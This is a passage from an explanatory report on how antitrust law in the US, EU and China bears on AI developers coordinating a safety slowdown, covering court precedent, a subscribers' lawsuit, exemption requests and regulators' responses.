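The features that would make a pause work, such as firm promises, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement under antitrust law. A safety motive may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would endanger the public. The judges held that antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and that defendants cannot argue otherwise for a particular industry. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about a catastrophic danger to people outside the market. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages if the court is not lenient.

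Other lawyers are less worried. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run and are lawful. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, thinks the developers made trouble for themselves by talking about a slowdown when they could have described joint safety procedures that happened to delay some releases.

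The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September essay. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that make them, arguing that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). They treat the public replies to Amodei as part of the agreement and also cite the July letter, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026). Public approval of the same idea is fairly weak evidence of a binding deal, but the case shows that private citizens can sue regardless of the government's position.

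Competition law also guards against companies cooperating to keep standards low. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on technology to clean exhaust fumes, they agreed not to clean them better than the law required. AI developers who meet to discuss safety could likewise agree to do only the minimum that suits them all.

### Guidance, an exemption or a law

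Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a joint slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

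Competition officials of both parties have been sceptical too. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

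Most of the competition experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. In 2014 the two federal agencies used general guidance to reassure companies that wanted to share technical information about cyberattacks. A similar statement on AI would help companies share jailbreaks and incident reports. According to Just Security, company lawyers still sometimes block such sharing. Such a statement would do less to help companies coordinate a slowdown, because the 2014 statement did not cover decisions about what to sell and when.

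In July 2026 senators drafted an exemption, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It covers AI security threats such as stolen weights, distillation and tampering with models. These are mostly attacks from outside, so the bill would probably not protect an agreement among developers to hold back their own work.

Guidance sets out what federal officials will do, but, as the subscribers' lawsuit shows, it does not bind judges, state prosecutors or private citizens. Congress could remove the remaining legal risk by requiring developers to stop at a set danger threshold, as Felstead suggests, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

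A slowdown that included Chinese developers would need permission in several countries. The EU's Article 101 bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts some that bring technical progress and share the benefits with consumers. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) suggests ways for developers to cooperate on safety under Article 101. China's anti-monopoly law expressly forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, though it also allows exceptions in the public interest. An American waiver would therefore not be enough for a pact between OpenAI and Alibaba. The two companies would face much less legal risk if each government ordered its own developers to observe the same limit.
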